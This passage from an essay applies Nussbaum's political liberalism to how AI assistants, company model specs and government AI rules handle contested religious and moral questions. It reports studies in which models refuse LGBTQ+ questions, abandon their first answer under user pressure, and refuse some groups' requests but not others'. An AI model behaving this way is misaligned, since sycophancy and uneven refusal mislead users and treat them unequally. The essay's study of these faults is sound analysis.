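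The further argument that a gay man cannot change his orientation, while a religious woman can change her church, is weaker than it looks. Nobody can simply decide to stop believing in God, and Nussbaum bases respect on conscience and the search for meaning, whether or not a person could have turned out otherwise. A bisexual woman who could be happy with a man has as strong a complaint as the gay man does.

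The believer's best case begins with the fact that people who tell her that her church is wrong about gay relationships often also mean that she is a bigot. That ranks her as a person, whereas telling her that her church is wrong about the Trinity is only disagreement. She may also have organised her life around her church's rules, for instance by staying in a difficult marriage or remaining single. And in some places she has little power. In Sweden, where one adult in twenty shares her view, a young Pentecostal may have more to fear from saying what she believes than a gay colleague has from mentioning his husband.

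So the two sentences can do the same kind of wrong, but usually not to the same degree, and which one does more harm depends on the country. This is a problem for a developer that wants one default for the whole world. The developer could use the same answer everywhere and rely mainly on its opening statement of equality to protect whoever is more exposed to harm. It should not treat the difference in harm as permission to demean the woman, since an assistant can protect her brother's standing without calling her hateful.

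A gay fifteen-year-old in her congregation is a harder case, for the reason Okin gave about daughters. If the assistant doesn't say whether his church is right, he has to deal with the church's teaching on his own. Without ruling on his church's theology, the assistant can still tell him that he is nobody's inferior, that many religious people would accept him as he is, and where he can find someone safe to talk to. Okin would probably think this was not enough.

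### What researchers have measured

To learn how assistants treat these users, researchers would have to ask the plain question many times, without giving the assistant a persona or instructions, and sort the answers into statements about equality, morality and fact. The closest studies measured other things.

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Among the sensitive topics, models refused questions about LGBTQ+ people most often, 42% of the time. They answered questions about gender equality more readily, but their answers were often far from those of survey respondents in the region. A model counted as refusing if it did not choose a point on a scale. Some prompts asked it to imagine being, say, Moroccan, or to say how an average Moroccan would respond. A model that refuses such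 prompts may still readily tell a user what it thinks of his relationship.

The language of the question may affect the answer a good deal. Zahraei and colleagues found that answers to prompts in Arabic, Persian or Turkish matched local surveys less well than answers to prompts in English. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared how models responded to 353 opinions in several languages. Claude was neutral on 328 of them in English, 301 in Chinese and 184 in Arabic. GPT agreed with 63 in Chinese and 160 in Arabic.

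These opinions covered much more than sexuality, so the figures do not show that assistants tell Arabic speakers whether gay relationships are wrong. But if the pattern held for this question, a developer could test the assistant's careful answer in English and never notice that it might be taking a side when users in Cairo ask in Arabic. Which side it took would matter a great deal to a gay user there.

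On sexual ethics more broadly, Bierzyński's *Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the AI era* tested 15 models in Polish on 20 statements from the Polish bishops' rules for preparing couples for marriage. The models' average conformity with the teaching was 2.17 on a five-point scale. This score gives some indication of where the models stand when a researcher asks them to rate a doctrine, but not of whether an assistant would contradict the Church if a Catholic couple asked it for help with their wedding.

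*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real advice, using moral dilemmas drawn from the respected texts of several religions. When five leading models did not know the user's faith, they gave advice from what the paper calls a secular therapeutic default. When a one-line prompt named the faith, their first answer was faithful to it, but they did not reliably keep to that answer once the user pressed for a different one. Something similar could happen to the answer proposed above. The man may reply, "But you don't really think there's anything wrong with it?" and the woman, "But you do see that the Bible is clear?" If the assistant then agreed with each of them, it would no longer be giving both the same answer.

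Other research asks models to predict public opinion. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) has them estimate, for example, how justifiable Argentines in 2017 would have rated homosexuality on a scale from 1 to 10. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models, some as old as GPT-2, overstated the acceptance of most behaviour compared with surveys, and that homosexuality was among the topics where they most understated the differences between countries. An assistant with that fault might tell the woman that hardly anyone still agrees with her church. That would be false, and she could reasonably feel excluded.

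## Company rules for contested questions: OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers cannot write a separate instruction for every question about God or sex, so they write general rules and train the assistant to apply them. Several now publish these rules in documents that *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls model specifications. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude.

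### What OpenAI tells ChatGPT to do

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the model within OpenAI's limits and the businesses' instructions. Some rules hold in every conversation, but users can switch off others by asking.

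OpenAI made its clearest statements about contested moral questions before this revision. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) told the assistant not to steer users towards its own agenda and to be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* quotes the company's admission that the assistant might "remain neutral on topics some consider morally wrong or offensive". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company doesn't want to rule on moral questions and won't use ChatGPT's system messages to compromise the assistant's objectivity.

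These ideas probably still guide ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Some people consider it morally wrong for a black woman to marry a white man. A political liberal like Nussbaum would let the assistant explain what those people believe, but would not let it stay neutral about whether the couple are everyone else's equals. A rule of neutrality therefore needs an exception for equal citizenship, and someone at the company has to decide what that exception covers.

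The October version covers user autonomy in more detail. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would be paternalistic. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

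This suits the woman whose parents have chosen a husband for her. ChatGPT could raise something she has overlooked, but it could not conclude that she secretly wants to refuse. The rule's implications are less clear once she has decided to trust her father's judgment. If "agency" means having a real choice, including the choice to defer, it is close to what Rawls and Nussbaum call political autonomy. If it means that people live better the more they decide for themselves, OpenAI has adopted something like Raz's ideal, and an assistant trained on it might keep reopening a question she considers settled.

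OpenAI also wants models to follow relevant social norms, which is usually harmless. But a model that deferred to local norms in Jakarta might stop telling a gay user that he is equal to everyone else. Under Nussbaum's principles, the model would have to put the statement of equality ahead of those norms.

### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

Anthropic published *Claude's constitution*, written mostly by Amanda Askell, in January 2026. It relies less on rules than OpenAI's approach does. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles of action, and thinks the October revision increased the difference.

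The constitution still contains fairly definite guidance on contested questions. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on every side of a moral or political divide. By default, Claude should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence is for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect choices it would not make itself.

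The comparison with a civil servant is surprising from a private company. Civil servants keep their opinions about religion to themselves because they work for a state that belongs to believers and unbelievers alike. Anthropic has applied a norm that Nussbaum defends for public officials to a commercial product. This choice doesn't show that the company owed anybody such restraint, since a private business can choose to treat its customers as a good public office would.

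Anthropic comes closest to political liberalism when it asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. Nussbaum would ask who is included, because the standard becomes too weak to protect women if the range includes people who deny that women are men's equals. The standard would be roughly her own if it included only people who respect others as equals.

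### Whether the documents mention religion

Wingate and colleagues, who measured how rarely assistants bring up religion, looked for an explanation in the two documents and found almost no mentions of religion in either. They infer that nobody told the models to leave it out, and suggest that training may favour secular or therapeutic advice.

For OpenAI, they cite the 2025 Model Spec, which the company has since replaced, so their finding may not hold for the current version. Their description fits Anthropic's January constitution, where religion comes up mostly in passing, as when Anthropic hopes that people of many religions and worldviews will have reason to welcome Claude.

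A rule like "Offer balanced information on contested questions" can cover religion without mentioning it, because it applies to the existence of God as much as to gun control. But the rule is little help in answering the man whose father has died. His question isn't about anything contested, so a model could follow the rule perfectly without ever mentioning his priest.

Wingate and colleagues want companies to have explicit, defensible policies on religion. Nussbaum's argument doesn't require this, but it suggests how to write such a policy. Virginia's bill was objectionable because it singled out Christianity for public funding. A rule that told an assistant to mention clergy only to Christians would repeat that mistake on a small scale. The policy could avoid it by telling the assistant to mention religious support, where relevant, among other kinds of support.

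### A rule and a single answer

A published rule is closer to an official endorsement than any single answer is, because people at the company discussed, adopted and signed the rule, while an answer is partly random and the company may never have seen it. If OpenAI told its models to treat faith as a coping mechanism, believers could object even if they never used ChatGPT.

But deliberation does not give a company authority to speak for its users. OpenAI's rule about faith would be an insult from a large business. Whether it would also be the same kind of wrong as establishing a church depends on how we resolve the doubts about private speakers that the schoolteacher case raised.

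Company rules also shape later answers through training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write training examples. A careless phrase about religion in the constitution could therefore affect thousands of answers to people who have never read it.

Publishing its rules can also protect a company. According to Anthropic, publication lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. If Claude sneers at a Pentecostal user, published rules that call for respect and balance give her some reason to regard the sneer as a malfunction, whereas without them she would have to guess whether the company intended it.

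Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to. This is a fair excuse for a new fault but a poor one for a fault that a company has known about for years. Guo and Wolfe introduce tests of how well models follow the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes an outside audit that compares companies' published rules with how their models answer and grade answers. Once a company can measure how far its models depart from its rules, people can reasonably draw conclusions from the faults it leaves uncorrected.

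### Stating a view, declining and surveying

Suppose a user asks, "Is abortion wrong?" and the developer wants one default for everybody.

A developer could have the assistant state a view. Nussbaum thinks frank disagreement between friends can be a form of respect, and a user who knows what the assistant's makers think can argue back or go elsewhere. But this default would give the same answer to millions of strangers, some of whom have built their lives around the question. One user might have had an abortion at nineteen, and another might have given up a career in midwifery rather than take part in one. Whichever answer the developer chose for a product meant for the general public, it would imply that one of them had made a serious mistake. Nussbaum's argument against this default would apply most clearly if a public school or a government office supplied the assistant.

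The assistant could decline to discuss abortion, which would contradict neither woman and would suit people who don't want any moral advice from a machine. But declining becomes a problem when the assistant does it for some subjects and not others. If it discusses boyfriend trouble with girls but refuses to with boys, a gay teenager will conclude that it disapproves of gay relationships. Declining is also a mistake when the question is about equality. Nussbaum would think it far worse for an assistant to say "I don't take positions on whether women should have the same rights as men" than to say that they should.

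Anthropic's rule lets Claude say that it has a view but keep it private, which is more honest than pretending to have none. The reply can still make users uncomfortable. A pupil whose teacher said "I do have an opinion about your religion, but I'd rather not share it" would probably assume the opinion was negative. Claude could lessen the discomfort by giving all users the same reply, whatever their beliefs, and telling them that it does so.

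An assistant that surveys what people believe behaves like Nussbaum's schoolteacher. Her argument supports this default most strongly, provided the survey is fair and doesn't treat equal citizenship as open to debate. A survey would be unfair if it gave the case for legal abortion in the words of a philosopher and the case against in the words of an angry caller to a radio programme, even though the assistant could claim to have covered both.

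No answer can include every view. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, criticise a measure of pluralism that always rises when an answer includes another perspective, because longer answers are harder to read and adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less. They propose judging any answer, including one that surveys different views, by asking the people it is about.

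### Answers that opposing sides approve

Jonathan Stray had already proposed this idea, which he calls *maximum equal approval*, in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). When someone asks about a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage should agree on both sides. Stray rejects the simpler aim of an AI that never changes anyone's beliefs, because such an AI would have to lie to people who were about to change their minds.

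The 2026 paper makes the definition precise. For a possible answer *y*, let *s*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) and *s*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) be the approval scores that it gets from the two sides, from 0 to 1. Some answers are wasteful, in the sense that another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain after removing these make up the *Pareto frontier*, *P*. The neutral answer, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

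*y*\* = the *y* in *P* that minimises |*s*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) − *s*<sub>2</sub>(*y*)|

Here is an example with invented scores for four answers to a question about abortion law.

| Answer | People for legal abortion | People against | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for legal abortion | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gives the best case for each side | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 | Yes |
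| Refuses to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |
| Argues against legal abortion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.45 | Yes |

Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but it is ruled out because both prefer the answer that presents each side's case. That answer counts as neutral because it has the smallest approval gap on the frontier. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only as the other's falls, so if the frontier is continuous and has answers that favour each side, it contains exactly one point where approval is equal. Researchers who test a limited number of answers may not find an answer at that point.

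Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted toward either side. Five models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, gave their default answers to each question. GPT 5.4, the OpenAI model, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. This produced eight answers to each of the 200 questions, for a total of 1,600.

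The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States. Participants gave their position on four of the issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". They gave 208,152 ratings in total.

On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The balanced answer reached maximum equal approval most often, and its approval differed between the sides by less than 5% on average. Its approval was less than 10% lower than that of an answer arguing for the participant's own side. This suggests that fewer users would leave a balanced assistant for one that agrees with them than developers might fear.

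Default answers from every model except Grok got more approval on average from the liberal side. Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, and most models' defaults leaned conservative on a few issues. Answers to slanted questions got much lower approval than answers to neutral ones. This matters because users often ask about abortion or immigration when they are already angry.

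### Approval and equal standing

People would probably not approve of an answer that openly demeaned their side, so high approval from both sides is some evidence that an answer insults neither. It is much better evidence than a developer's own opinion that its assistant sounds fair.

But Stray and colleagues did not ask participants whether an answer implied that people like them counted for less. Participants rated statements about approval, bias, fairness, trusting and using the model, and whether the answer summed up the issue and included their view. These ratings all rose and fell together, and the researchers conclude that they had measured one underlying attitude, approval driven by ideology. A question about standing might have produced the same pattern, but it might also have identified a few answers that people liked and still found condescending.

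Each participant saw only one answer per issue, so nobody could compare how the assistant treated them with how it treated others. A gay man who asks about his relationship, and then asks whether straight relationships are wrong, can see whether the assistant treats the two differently, which a rating of a single answer would not show.

The scores are also averages for each side of a policy question, which can hide a smaller group's reaction. People for and against more immigration might both approve of an answer that treats immigrants only as labour and expense. An immigrant could feel she was being discussed like cattle, but there might be too few people like her in the survey to move either average.

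Equal approval is hardest to reconcile with Nussbaum where one side denies the other's equality. If researchers had run this study in Alabama in 1955 and included segregation, the answer with maximum equal approval among white citizens, or even among all citizens, would have presented black people's equal rights as one of two positions. An assistant built on Nussbaum's principles would affirm those rights and accept the segregationists' disapproval. Stray and colleagues also mention the option of seeking approval in proportion to the number of people on each side, but that would make the problem worse for an unpopular minority.

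Their reason for wanting neutrality also differs from Nussbaum's. They cite Mill and Rawls, but they also argue that neutrality keeps both sides' trust in a shared source of information. That is a good reason to build such an assistant, but it would no longer apply if people trusted an assistant that subtly ranked them. On Nussbaum's account, the ranking would still be wrong.

The closing sentence of the balanced answers also needs care. Nussbaum points out that some believers think the truth is plain to anyone who listens to the right authority. They would have to give up that belief to accept that "reasonable people disagree about this", but not to accept that "people disagree about this". The participants approved of the balanced answers anyway, but those answers were about policies such as abortion law. An evangelical might be less willing to accept the word "reasonable" in an answer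 about salvation.

A developer could still use approval as a test. It could survey people about draft answers on religion, include enough Jehovah's Witnesses, Sikhs and atheists, and ask respondents what each answer implies about people like them. It would have to fix the statement of equality beforehand so that no group could vote it out.

Stray and colleagues think the public needs some widely trusted neutral models, but they don't think every AI should be neutral. Nussbaum could agree, since their view allows a Catholic charity to have a Catholic assistant.

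### Whether neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI system can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what would count as neutral and because bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and users' interactions with a model. Wingate and colleagues cite similar evidence from Buyl and colleagues, who found that the ideology of 19 language models varied with the part of the world they came from and concluded that complete neutrality might be unattainable.

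This is a serious objection to a company that advertises a neutral assistant. It is a weaker objection to Nussbaum, who never claimed full neutrality. She would limit what a state may say about the good life because she is morally committed to citizens' equality, not because she thinks a state can avoid moral commitments.

Fisher and colleagues cite Raz, a critic of neutrality, for the remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose ways for developers to approximate it. Nussbaum's argument adds a distinction between departures from neutrality that an approximation might treat as equivalent. An assistant departs from neutrality both when it tells a sexist that women are his equals and when it tells an Amish farmer that obedience is childish, but Nussbaum would require the first statement and object to the second.

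The objection still leaves Nussbaum with a difficulty, because somebody has to decide which disputes are about equality and which are about the good life, and that decision is not neutral either. Many Catholics think reserving the priesthood for men has nothing to do with women's equality, and many feminists think it obviously does. Nussbaum would let the Church decide who can be a priest. If an American company agrees with her and a Chinese company does not, their assistants will treat the same Catholic user differently, and neither company can appeal to neutrality to show that it is right.

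### Accuracy

Questions of fact need different treatment from value disputes. Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. If approval decided the answers to factual questions, an assistant would have to distort the truth whenever one side disliked it. Anthropic similarly limits Claude's reticence to questions without clear evidence.

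A correction can even protect people's standing. Suppose a user asks, "Why do Muslims worship the moon?" Muslims do not, and an assistant that responded with a survey of opinions would be passing on a slur. It can tell the user he is mistaken without ranking him below anyone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle questions with false premises.

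Accuracy alone does not prevent a ranking, however. As Stray observes, people can deceive using only true statements. An assistant could introduce one religion by its hospitals and every other religion by its scandals without saying anything false.

Many questions are partly factual and partly moral. If a user asks whether an embryo is a human life, the assistant can say that it is alive and belongs to the human species, because biologists do not dispute that. Embryology cannot settle whether it has the same right to life as the woman carrying it, so on that question the assistant should go back to describing what people believe.

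## A government that orders neutral AI

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules for contested questions, and it is doubtful whether a private company can commit the wrong Nussbaum describes, though a government certainly can. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order about the language models that US federal agencies buy, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Nussbaum does not seem to have written about the order, but her argument can apply to it without being extended to companies.

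### What agencies may buy

Under the order, agencies may buy only models built in line with two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. *Ideological neutrality* requires it not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI, or diversity, equity and inclusion, is the usual name for programmes meant to help groups that employers and universities have tended to exclude. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

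Trump does not define "ideological", but he calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and describes it at some length. He says it includes distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on either ground, and using the concepts of critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. His examples include an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races.

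The order binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It does not bind states or school districts, so it would not cover a homework assistant a local public school gives its pupils. Trump adds that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

### What changed by late 2026

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies how to carry out the order. He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it. National security systems are exempt, though he encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable.

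Vendors must at least provide an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts, results of political bias tests, and details of any changes a vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

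The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, soon brought DEI back. Its draft of a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of dogma. The final clause took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the GSA dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and now asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

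The order still stands. On 20 October a Pentagon official sent military buyers template contract language and reminded them that compliance was mandatory (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Whether requiring neutrality shows equal respect

A political liberal should welcome much of this. It would be odd to stop officials from favouring one view of life in speeches but let them do it through software they buy.

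The order's defenders can also point to a real problem. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes that researchers gave to seven chatbots in 2025. The mainstream ones mostly scored left of centre, consistent with earlier research and with Stray and colleagues' later approval study. The model that would celebrate every race except white people is a stronger example. A white user could discover the difference by making the same request for his own race and another, much as a gay man could by asking about straight relationships. The white user would then have some reason to think the product ranked him lower.

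But the order allows an ideological judgment as long as the user can readily see it, and vendors may meet this condition by disclosing a system prompt or similar documents. Disclosure does much more to justify such a judgment in a Catholic charity's assistant than in a government's. The title of Patrick Henry's tax bill stated that the money was for teachers of Christianity, and this openness was part of what made the bill objectionable. If a federal agency gave the public an assistant whose published instructions favoured atheism, the agency could satisfy the order and still rank believers below atheists.

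The order also lacks an explicit exception for equality. Suppose a veteran asks a government assistant whether black veterans deserve the same benefits as white ones. The assistant should say yes, and nobody is likely to call that ideological. If he asks whether a trans veteran deserves the same respect as anyone else, the answer in Nussbaum's state would also be yes, but an official testing for "unsolicited ideological content" might object if the assistant made the point without being asked.

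Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar complaint in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). She supports testing models for bias but says "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves officials a little room to pressure vendors, though less than the drafts did. Hickok's complaint that the rules are too weak is compatible with these worries, because a vague standard can be easy for most vendors to pass and still give an official an excuse to punish one he dislikes.

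The order does not mention religion. The word "ideological" might cover a model that argued for atheism, but only if the developer had made it do so on purpose. The cold answers that twenty models gave about joining the Jehovah's Witnesses were probably unintended, so an agency could buy any of those models without breaching this part of the order.

### Whether calling a view dogma demotes those who hold it

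Trump could have required neutrality without giving examples, but people who think racism persists in American institutions can read in an official document that their view belongs to a destructive ideology. Is that the same kind of act as declaring their religion false?

Nussbaum's argument probably doesn't rule out a government condemning most of the ideas on the list. It protects comprehensive doctrines, and a belief in unconscious bias is only a claim about psychology. Elected governments also routinely condemn their opponents' ideas. A president who calls socialism ruinous does not thereby make socialists second-class citizens, even if some of them have devoted their lives to socialism.

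A different objection to putting such claims on the list is that it could discourage assistants from reporting research. If a user asks whether employers treat applicants differently by race, a truth-seeking assistant should report what the research found, whether or not the finding suits supporters of DEI. A developer who reads the list as a warning may train the model to avoid the subject. The order would then undermine its own first principle, truth-seeking, but it would harm users' knowledge and not anybody's standing.

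The part about discrimination is harder to judge. Nussbaum allows the state to condemn doctrines that deny equality. Opponents of DEI think that preferring a job applicant because of her race denies the equality of the others, while many supporters think DEI programmes are needed to make people equal in practice. A government therefore cannot apply Nussbaum's test without first deciding what equality requires.

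The item that best fits Nussbaum's argument is "transgenderism", a word many trans people reject. For a trans woman who works at a federal agency, it refers to how she lives. When the head of the government that employs her lists it among the concepts of a destructive ideology, she can hardly take that as a remark about a theory. She also has grounds to worry about her prospects, because the same government decides on her promotion and issues her passport.

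Defenders of the order might answer that Trump was criticising what developers put into models, and that many Americans believe, often for religious reasons, that nobody can change sex. An assistant that treated their belief as bigotry would demean them. One of the order's examples is a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which almost anyone would find absurd. But a rule against taking sides on gender identity would have protected these believers without describing trans people's lives as part of an ideology.

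O'Connor's informed observer would notice that every dogma the order names belongs to one side of American politics. The Brookings researchers describe the pressure on companies as a demand for conservative values presented as neutrality. The observer would also know that mainstream chatbots leaned left, which gives an innocent explanation for the choice of left-wing examples, but not for the word "destructive" or for why a purchasing rule needed to pass judgment on trans people.

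Vought's guidance shows that the government can state the rule without the example. But omitting the example from later documents does not withdraw it. Jefferson's statute also opened by contradicting some citizens' beliefs, but only by referring to God, while the order opens by attacking the views it mentions.

### A government that buys a product

A government can involve itself in an assistant's answers by buying the assistant, using it to answer the public, or dictating what every company's assistant may say. These actions differ in how much they make the answers the state's own.

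Suppose an analyst at the Department of Agriculture uses an assistant to summarise crop reports. The state sends its own message through the conditions it attaches to buying the assistant. The department does not endorse everything the model might say about God, any more than a public library endorses every book it buys. If the assistant insults the analyst's religion, her employer should still deal with it, as it should with any tool that demeans its staff.

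Those conditions may affect people who never deal with the government, because a developer may prefer to train one model for all its customers. Stray and colleagues write that companies responded to the order by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. The Brookings researchers looked for a shift to the right among the mainstream chatbots and found one only in Grok, which moved right on one quiz but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on another. So far, the evidence that companies are paying attention to neutrality is stronger than the evidence that the government has changed the answers private users get on contested questions.

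### A government that answers through a chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services. A White House design team built it, the GSA runs it, and it draws on about 29,000 government websites (Stan 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

At first the chatbot told users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which Trump denies. By the next morning it was refusing to tell some users who had won. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got a refusal at about 9:15 while a colleague in Arkansas got an answer, but she got answers again later that day. The administration may have changed the chatbot's instructions, though David Nesting, a former government technology official, told her the cause could also be chance, stored answers or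 differences between the two models. The GSA did not immediately answer her questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

The result of an election is a fact, and refusing to state it does not rank anyone's view of life. The episode matters here because people took the chatbot's answers to be the government's. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) quotes Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, joking, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration." The joke works because an answer on America.gov is the government's answer, even if it embarrasses the president.

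The same would be true of an answer about religion. The chatbot told Lotz that it only handles government services and official information, so it should decline to say whether God exists, and a believer would have no more reason to mind than if a tax office declined. But instructions can fail, and if a federal website gave a Buddhist the answer that Grok 4.20 gave in the conversion study, her government would be telling her that her attraction to Catholicism might be grace, even though no official had written or read those words.

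The government could call a single answer like that a malfunction, but it has less excuse than a company for not fixing it, because it speaks for the Buddhist as well. A disclaimer would not help much either, because a government chatbot, unlike a teacher, has no private opinions and so cannot say that the answer is only its own.

From 2027, the government plans to let people use the site to apply for passports and enrol in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Nussbaum's worry about life chances will then also apply more directly, because someone who has just read a disparaging remark about her religion would have to ask the same assistant for her benefits. Vought's guidance singles out public-facing models only in a footnote, which allows agencies to ask for more documentation about them.

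### A government that dictates every assistant's values

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, go much further than the American order. They cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, whether or not the government buys them. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, equality and the rule of law, and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination, including discrimination based on belief.

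A Chinese liberal could object to these rules without relying on Nussbaum's argument, because they are coercive. On her account, an official set of values would still wrong people if the government only recommended it to developers, and a ban on discrimination by belief would not remove that wrong.

### Whose statement an answer is

American courts have had to decide who is speaking when private people supply a message and a government displays it. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court held that permanent monuments in a city park were the city's own speech even when private groups had donated them, because the city had chosen them and people take monuments in a public park to be the city's. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Court held that flags on a pole outside City Hall were not Boston's speech, because the city had let private groups raise flags there for years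 and had hardly controlled which ones.

These cases concern freedom of speech, not equal respect, but they suggest how to tell when a developer's default has become a state's statement. America.gov resembles the monuments because the government selected the models, put its name on the site and can change the instructions, and the public reasonably takes the answers as official. Google's or xAI's default therefore becomes the state's statement wherever the government leaves it in place. A public school's homework assistant is similar if the school presents it as part of its teaching. The crop analyst's assistant is closer to the flagpole because the department provides it but doesn't present the assistant's opinions as the department's.

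Under rules like China's, an assistant's answers are partly the state's. If the law forbids an assistant to do anything but praise socialism, a user learns nothing from that praise about what the company thinks, and she can reasonably treat it as her government's message. Answers on subjects the law doesn't cover, such as poetry, are still the company's. In practice, a nervous company may suppress more than the law requires, and users cannot tell which omissions the state ordered.

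If a government that admired Nussbaum ordered every assistant to survey views about God and to affirm that citizens are equal, it would take away some of the freedom that the state's own neutrality is supposed to protect. Those instructions are good for America.gov, but a law imposing them on everyone would prohibit the Catholic charity's Catholic assistant and an atheist society's atheist one. It would also force a racist's chatbot to state a principle that Nussbaum lets racists deny in speech.
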